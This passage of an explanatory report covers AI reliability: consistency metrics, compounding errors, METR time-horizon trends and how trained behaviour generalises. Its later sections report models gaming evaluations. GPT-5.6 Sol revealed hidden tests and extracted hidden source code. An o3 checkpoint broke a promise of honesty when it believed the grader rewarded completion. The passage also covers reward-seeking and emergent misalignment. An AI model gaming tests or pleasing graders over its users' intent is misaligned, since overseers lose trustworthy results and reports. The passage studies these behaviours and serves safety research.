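More reasoning before answering has a similar effect to a newer release. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra gets only 74.3% of families entirely right, but its pass@4 is 97.9%, the same as at the highest setting. The extra reasoning therefore prevents slips but hardly increases what the model can do. It is also short, averaging 204 tokens per answer compared with 14. The gains are largest on arithmetic and on tasks such as sorting words or rearranging letters, where the share of families entirely right rises from 57.2% to 98.3%. The kind of failure that Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 has thus become rare in the best models, as long as they take time to reason.

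Models still seldom admit that they can't answer. They declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the runs that Kelly and colleagues classed as wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Nobody labelled the correct answers in the same way, so it's unclear whether expressing doubt is a useful warning of an error.

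### Mistakes with images

Two language models classified the wrong answers and attributed about 73% and 72% of them to misreading an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so prompts with an image produced wrong answers at about twice the rate of prompts without one. Objects that partly hide one another, such as keys on a ring, repeatedly led to errors.

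Extra reasoning helps little on vision tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families it got entirely right from 67% to 70% on vision, compared with 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. If a model has miscounted the mugs in a picture, reasoning about the wrong number won't correct it. Larger models or more image data could still improve vision. GPT-6.2 Astra got 90.2% of vision families entirely right, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

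Another 8% of the wrong answers had a cause that resembles shortcut learning. The model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was asked. For instance, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. More text of the same kind might not help much, because it would contain many more copies of the original riddle than of any altered one.

### Whether the questions are really easy

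People also make mistakes on these questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original prompt, with pen and paper but no calculator. They got 90.8% of the answers right, and the reviewers attributed every miss to human error. Each of the top 12 models scored higher on a single attempt. The human score is high partly because the researchers kept only families whose original prompt at least three of the four people had solved. On all 315 candidate prompts, people were right 80.3% of the time.

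The scores therefore don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Nobody asked a person all four versions of a question four times each, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. On the candidate prompts, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematical tasks, while the models showed the opposite pattern. A person checking a model's work would catch many of the errors in counting objects, but someone who judges a model's reliability by how easy a question feels will often misjudge it.

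### Reliability in AI agents

Tests made up of single questions leave out much of what people want from an AI agent, which has to use tools, deal with people and take many steps, any of which can go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested as agents 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web and working with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench in which the agent handles an airline's customer requests. They left out the other 24 airline tasks, in which earlier researchers had found errors.

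Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also caused tool failures, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. They calculated twelve metrics across their four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How much the outcome, the kinds of action, the order of actions and the resources used vary between runs |
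| Robustness | How much accuracy falls after tool faults, changes of format or rewording |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, separates successes from failures, and does both together |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

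Accuracy rose much faster than this overall score. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer agents broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. But they became only slightly more consistent, and on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

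Rewording the instructions hurt agents more than broken tools did. Most agents recovered well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but casually rephrased instructions with abbreviations and typos considerably lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slight misreading still leads to the right one, whereas on GAIA it can lead to an entirely different web search. Some of the drop may also come from the rewordings themselves, since one that left out a necessary detail would make a good agent look fragile. An older model, GPT-4o, wrote them, and the filter described in the paper removes only formatting debris and very short texts.

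### Whether users would feel the gap

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, and this affects what a slow rise in the scores means. Their formula for the consistency of outcomes is:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)^2

Here p is the share of the five runs in which the agent completed the task. Each task therefore gets one of these scores:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
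|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

A task that the agent fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. If the agent learns to complete it four times out of five, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. An agent can therefore complete more tasks and still score lower on consistency. In an invented example with ten tasks, the old agent always completes two and never completes the other eight. The new agent always completes six and completes each of the other four in four runs out of five.

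| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 92% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 2 | 6 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Nearly every user would prefer the new agent, which succeeds every time on three times as many tasks, yet its consistency score is lower. The same effect may partly explain why larger models look less consistent, since a small model that can't do a task fails it every time, which counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks than on its easy ones.

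There is still a good argument for measuring consistency this way. The old agent's owner soon learns to give it only two jobs and can then stop checking. The new agent's owner may see one of the four unsteady tasks succeed three times in a row, stop checking, and miss the next failure. People had the same worry about arithmetic in 2024, since nobody relied on the early models that always got sums wrong. The metric is therefore useful for comparing agents with the same accuracy, but much less useful for showing whether agents have become more dependable over two years in which their accuracy also changed.

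The overall score also makes progress look slow because two of its metrics, robustness to tool faults and robustness to changed formats, had little room to rise. Most models were already close to the maximum on both, and together the two metrics make up two-ninths of the score.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that agents would become reliable if their accuracy got high enough. They accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from never failing. In their essay on the research, they add that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years, but the researchers don't expect it to.

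Pass^k gives credit only for success, so it avoids the problem with tasks that always fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that coding agents' pass^3 scores were one-third to one-half of their pass@3 scores. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents completed 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs but only 12 of them every time. Most tasks gave nearly the same result on each run, but a minority varied a great deal. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models used to automate medical assessments, found that several models that were flawless on one run failed completely on another. A test that runs each task once would miss failures like these, which users would notice.

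The newest models have improved quickly on this measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each one 20 times:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | not given here | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | not given here | 93.9% | 17.6% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, single-attempt accuracy rose by about a quarter, while the share of tasks completed all 20 times quadrupled. Consistency therefore improved faster than accuracy, the reverse of what Rabanser and colleagues found. Their 15 models included GPT-5.2 but not GPT-6 Astra, so the slow progress they measured may be limited to an earlier generation of models. The improvement isn't universal, since Kimi-K3 completed almost every task at least once but fewer than a fifth of them every time.

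GPT-6 Astra still fails on more than 40% of single attempts at these tasks. But most of its successes are on tasks it completed in all 20 runs, so a business could identify many tasks the agent handles dependably by testing each one repeatedly. Twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence, so confirming that the agent completes a task correctly 99.9% of the time would take thousands of test runs.

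## How small error rates add up over long tasks

An agent that must succeed twenty times in a row has little room for error, and a single long task can be just as demanding. Repairing a large program may take hundreds of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing all H steps is:

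success = r^H

The formula is the same as for pass^k, with the steps of one task in place of separate attempts. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a ten-step expense claim 90% of the time, but a 100-step software repair only 37% of the time. To finish the repair 99% of the time, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right.

Compounding also makes small improvements valuable. If the agent's errors fall from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, its success rate on the repair rises from 37% to 90%. At any given success rate, it can finish tasks about ten times as long. So a model whose single-step accuracy seems stuck just below 100% may still be making large gains on long tasks.

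### When agents notice their mistakes

The formula no longer holds if the agent can correct itself. Suppose it notices a share c of its mistakes in time to undo them and try the step again. The chance that a step ends up right is then:

r / (1 − c(1 − r))

If an agent gets 99% of steps right and catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none. A programming agent can often catch its mistakes by running tests after each change. But an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, and a mistake it misses may make later ones more likely, as when a self-driving car drifts into positions that weren't in its training data.

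Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured compounding in nine older models, including six open ones with between 1.2 billion and 671 billion parameters. In one of four kinds of task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to look up each next link. These are the success rates of four of the models:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
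| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Per-step reliability rose with size among the open models, but the correlation was weak (0.36), and no model reached 100% on any non-trivial task. Mittal concludes that every model must fail on a long enough task. This conclusion holds only if reliability stays below some fixed level below 100% at every step and the agent can't repair its mistakes. These models rarely recovered from mistakes, and in long runs their per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

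The decline in the table is steeper than r^H would give. Qwen2.5 72B followed eight links 87% of the time, so it should have followed sixteen about 75% of the time, but it managed only 13%. All the rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 trials for each, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are less credible. They include 42% success on eight-step tasks, supposedly from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%.

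### Measuring tasks in human time

Nobody can say how many steps it takes to fix a real bug. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the time horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs.

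The tests METR used until mid-2026 contain 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take from a few seconds to at most 30 hours. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

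Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is a slope that determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon that METR had published by March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.59. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of about ten.

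Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and more recent models have improved faster. For models from 2024 and 2025, *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months and reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in November 2026.

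### The limits of measurement in 2026

By 2026 the tests were almost too easy for the leading models. Few tasks were long enough to show where Opus 4.6 starts to fail, so the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. There was no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks, but it did very well on a handful of them about optimising code, which was enough to raise the original estimate.

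In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Even so, the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that shifts all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. The trend is therefore much better established than any single horizon.

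OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different problem, which eWeek (2026) described in a July article about METR's evaluation. Sol broke the rules of the tests more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. It sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

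| Scoring of rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures makes the most sense for someone who wants to rely on the agent, because an agent that finds the answer by breaking the rules hasn't behaved acceptably. But the low figure may then reflect Sol's willingness to cheat as much as its ability to do long tasks honestly.

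METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models did worse where the work required judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### A constant risk of failure

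The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model of how success declines with length, which he later revised in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. In the original model, an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task requires. This risk is the *hazard rate*. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

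success = 2^(−t/h)

horizon at p = h · log2(1/p)

This is the continuous-time version of r^H. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 as long, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700 as long.

The table applies both models to Opus 4.6. The last column uses a version of the logistic curve in which all AI models share a slope of about 0.84, which lowers the 50% horizon to about 8.4 hours.

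| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, own slope (0.59) | Logistic, shared slope (0.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds | 8 seconds |

The logistic curve fits the data better, and Ord now agrees that the hazard probably isn't constant. His revision draws on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard curve in survival statistics that lets the hazard rise or fall over time. A shape value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls as the task goes on. *The Half-Life Tax* gives Hamilton's values as about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. In METR's tests on tasks left out of the fitting, the Weibull curve predicted success about as well as most logistic versions, but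 the logistic curve with a shared slope did best.

The risk of an error at each step may appear to fall over a task because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never makes an error on half of its tasks and has a 10% chance of making one at each step of the others. Its average risk at the first step is 5%. Nearly all the runs that get through 50 steps without an error are on the easier tasks, so the average risk among them is close to zero, although the agent hasn't become more reliable.

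Evidence from repeated runs supports this explanation. To explain what a 50% success rate means, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result. That share would be only about 60% if runs were independent and task length alone determined the odds. Much of the failure on long tasks is therefore persistent, like the failures on easy questions, rather than the result of bad luck at some step. This also explains how the risk could rise within Mittal's runs and still fall across METR's tasks. Mittal followed agents through tasks of one kind, while METR's curve compares many different tasks.

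The two models agree at 50% by design and diverge as the required success rate rises. At 99%, where the data are thinnest, they differ by a factor of more than 30 if Opus 4.6 keeps its own slope. METR says it doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The published slope is also sensitive to a few odd failures. The logistic curve implies almost perfect success on tasks of a few seconds, but models occasionally fail these too, which flattens the whole fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had strictly improved. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

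Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, because some tasks listed as short are really long. After a rough correction for this, METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.77 instead of 0.59, much closer to the shared 0.84. The correction is very uncertain, but the shared slope also gives better predictions, and together they make a slope near 0.8 more believable than 0.6.

### How fast failures fall on a fixed task

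People usually discuss the trend in terms of longer and longer tasks, but it also implies something about tasks whose length stays the same. Under the logistic curve, the probability of failure is:

failure = (t/h)^β / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When the task length t is much shorter than the 50% horizon h, (t/h)^β is small and the denominator is close to 1, so the failure rate is roughly (t/h)^β. Each doubling of h then divides the failure rate by about 2^β, and cutting it tenfold takes log2(10)/β, or about 3.3/β, doublings.

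| Slope | Cut in failures per doubling | Doublings for a tenfold cut | If h doubles every 4 months | If h doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (Opus 4.6) | 1.5 times | 5.6 | 22 months | 39 months |
| 0.84 (shared) | 1.8 times | 4.0 | 16 months | 28 months |
| 1 (as with constant hazard) | 2 times | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |

At the recent pace, the failure rate on a fixed short task should fall tenfold about every year and a half. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about as long as the one before, as Rabanser and colleagues expect.

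For a task that takes a person 15 minutes, the curves imply that Opus 4.6 fails about 5% of the time with the shared slope and 9% with its own, shallower slope. If horizons kept doubling every four months after Anthropic released the model in February 2026, the leading model would reach 99.9% success on such tasks in mid-2028 with the shared slope, or in late 2029 with the shallower one. On tasks that take a full working day, it would reach that rate between early 2030 and mid-2031.

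These dates are earlier than most of the data-scaling laws for driving and robots would suggest, but the horizon trend plots failures against time rather than the amount of data. Developers did much more than add data and parameters over those years. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The trend therefore shows how fast the whole industry is improving on such tasks, and scale alone might deliver much less.

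### What could break the extrapolation

The most serious problem would be a floor on the failure rate. METR also tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%, however short the task, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the ordinary curve. Under that cap, the failure rate would never fall below 0.5%, so there would be no task length at which a model succeeds 99.9% of the time. Results from 228 tasks can't rule out such a floor, especially since some failures at that level may come from faults in the tasks.

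The slope could also change from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.84 is followed by one with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.59. Failures on 15-minute tasks would fall from 15% to 9%, but they would have fallen to about 4% if the slope had stayed the same. A developer who trained mainly for long, difficult projects might cause this unintentionally. There is little sign of this pattern so far. The shared slope predicts results best, which suggests that much of the apparent variation between models is noise, and according to *The Half-Life Tax*, the shape of Hamilton's curves doesn't depend on model size.

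A more technical doubt concerns the link between task length and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so the formula is a poor guide to how failure varies with length in that range. For an AI model, a half-hour task in these tests is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The estimate for a fixed task is less affected because it depends on how quickly the models' underlying ability grows. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated that ability directly, it followed almost exactly the same path as the logistic horizons.

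The largest uncertainty is whether any of this applies outside the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the software that runs trained models.

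Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates from real work with extrapolations of METR's trend. By September, the extrapolated 80% horizon of the leading models was 26.7 hours, while Naam's estimates correspond to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap shrinks when both figures cover the same models, but the extrapolated horizons are still 33 and 41 times as long.

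The comparison is indirect because the 26.7-hour figure comes from converting another index of AI capability into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. It is also well beyond the range where METR considers its own estimates reliable. Naam discusses another objection, that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

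If agents' horizons on real work started lower but grew at the same rate, a tenfold cut in failures would take just as long, though agents would reach any given reliability later. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, with very different horizons. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, failures in ordinary work will take considerably longer than a year and a half to fall tenfold.

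## Whether trained good behaviour carries over to new situations

An agent that fails at a long task has usually made a mistake it couldn't repair. But an agent can also work skilfully towards something its developers didn't want, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code during METR's tests. Greater skill makes mistakes rarer but doesn't ensure that the agent uses that skill for the intended purpose, so scale might solve only the first problem.

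### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Outside its training distribution, an agent suffers a *capability failure* if it stops doing anything sensible, and shows *goal misgeneralisation* if it stays competent but pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this difference experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small neural networks that played arcade-style games.

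One of the games was CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

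Agents in mazes made similar errors. One had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, since its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered. Another earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

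More levels of the same kind would not have corrected the CoinRun agent. Let q be the share of training levels in which the coin isn't at the end, and L the average reward that an agent misses on such a level by running straight to the end:

average reward lost by always going right = q · L

If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, going right earns exactly as much as going for the coin, whether the agent trains on a thousand levels or a billion. Extra levels only make the agent better at dodging enemies. If going right can fail in 2% of levels, a million levels include 20,000 such cases. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle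 coins anywhere. One of the mazes needed more variety, because an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

Scale alone can therefore correct a wrong goal if the training distribution already contains cases in which that goal fails. The system learns from these cases slowly, as it does from other rare cases. If the distribution contains no such cases, only different data will help, and someone may have to notice which cases are missing.

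With better training, an agent that would have failed for lack of skill can instead competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent has to train in varied enough surroundings to acquire robust skills before it can misuse them, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail in new ones. It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will acquire. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour, but note that the field still lacks a principled way to predict behaviour from an agent's training history.

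### Narrow training with broad effects

Unlike these game-playing agents, language models have already learned a great deal about human conduct before anyone trains them to behave well. A small amount of further training can therefore change their behaviour far outside the cases it covers. In 2025 Betley and colleagues, followed by other groups, found that models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, could also start giving harmful advice or deceiving people in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that a model can write as many different characters, and training on insecure code makes it more likely to write as the kind of character who would produce such code.

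Narrow training damages a model's answers to some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow training, partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly did less damage elsewhere while fitting the narrow data equally well.

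OpenAI researchers have tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one copy, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. This copy scored higher than the other on 44 of 53 separately built tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and its scores were significantly lower on three.

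In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The good behaviour evidently carried over from health to programming, but a score of 0.40 out of 1 is still far from reliable.

The reward made the difference, rather than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not significantly improve on any of ten representative tests. When they rewarded the beneficial traits, it improved on seven. This is targeted data, so it doesn't count as scale alone. But the developers had to name only fifteen general traits, which is much less work than listing every situation in which a model might misbehave.

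The beneficial training also limited the spread of later harm. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models further on a small data set (fine-tuning) to give bad medical advice. One had been through the beneficial training, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far their scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial training |
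|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Without the beneficial training, bad medical lessons did about as much damage outside medicine as within it, but with the training, most of the damage was limited to medicine. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training protected the model, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

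Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model with 20 billion parameters but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their artificial conversations weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured how closely alignment tests agree with one another across OpenAI's models. The average correlation was about 0.11, which is higher than chance would produce but low enough that a good score on one test is a poor guide to the score on another.

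### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's work. A model may then learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that, regardless of what its developers or users want. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

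Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by fine-tuning each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Putting these claims in the prompt would have worked less well, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

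They applied this to OpenAI's o3, using versions saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
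|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in 14 coding tests with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices between those other authorities changed relatively little.

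These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, so they don't show how often a finished product behaves this way. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something in the invented documents favoured one side. But they cite signs of the same thing in newer models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected traces of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes, although the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

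Adding varied data fixed the CoinRun agent, but it may not work when a model is trained with a grader. New coin positions helped because always going right then failed on some levels. With a grader, the reward is the grader's verdict, so a model that predicts the verdict correctly loses no reward on any example, and q in the formula above is zero in every data set. If the model predicts wrongly, the penalty may only teach it to predict the verdict better.

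More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. A general account of how traits spread starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Applied to training, its main term is:

change in how common a trait is ∝ covariance between the trait and the reward

If a share s of the model's attempts show the trait, and those attempts earn D more reward on average than the others, the covariance is s(1 − s)D. For the same D, a trait that appears in half of all attempts therefore spreads about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1%, and a trait that never appears can't spread. A trait can spread without causing the higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that didn't affect the reward still became more common when it was positively correlated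 with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for such pressures. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. As an invented example, suppose a million training attempts are divided equally among ten environments, each with its own trick for earning a higher score. Each trick can be useful in 100,000 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all million. With 1,000 environments, each trick can be useful in only 1,000 attempts, but working out what the grader rewards can still be useful in all of them.

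*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before reward-seeking dominates. The relation is roughly a power law. But doing what the user intended also works almost everywhere, so variety should favour it too. Which strategy spreads faster presumably depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want. A more accurate grader would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking but might not remove it.

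### Erratic or systematic failures

A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that behaves unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is in models' mistakes. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias^2 + variance

incoherence = variance / error

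Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, as when a model chooses the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI risk. The models, all now old, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error was erratic, partly because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were still more erratic, although about equally accurate.

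As Qwen3 models got larger, a smaller share of their errors on easy questions was erratic. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose, although that trend was noisy. The result for easy questions agrees with those on Humanity's First Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra's few remaining failures mostly occurred on the same prompts every time.

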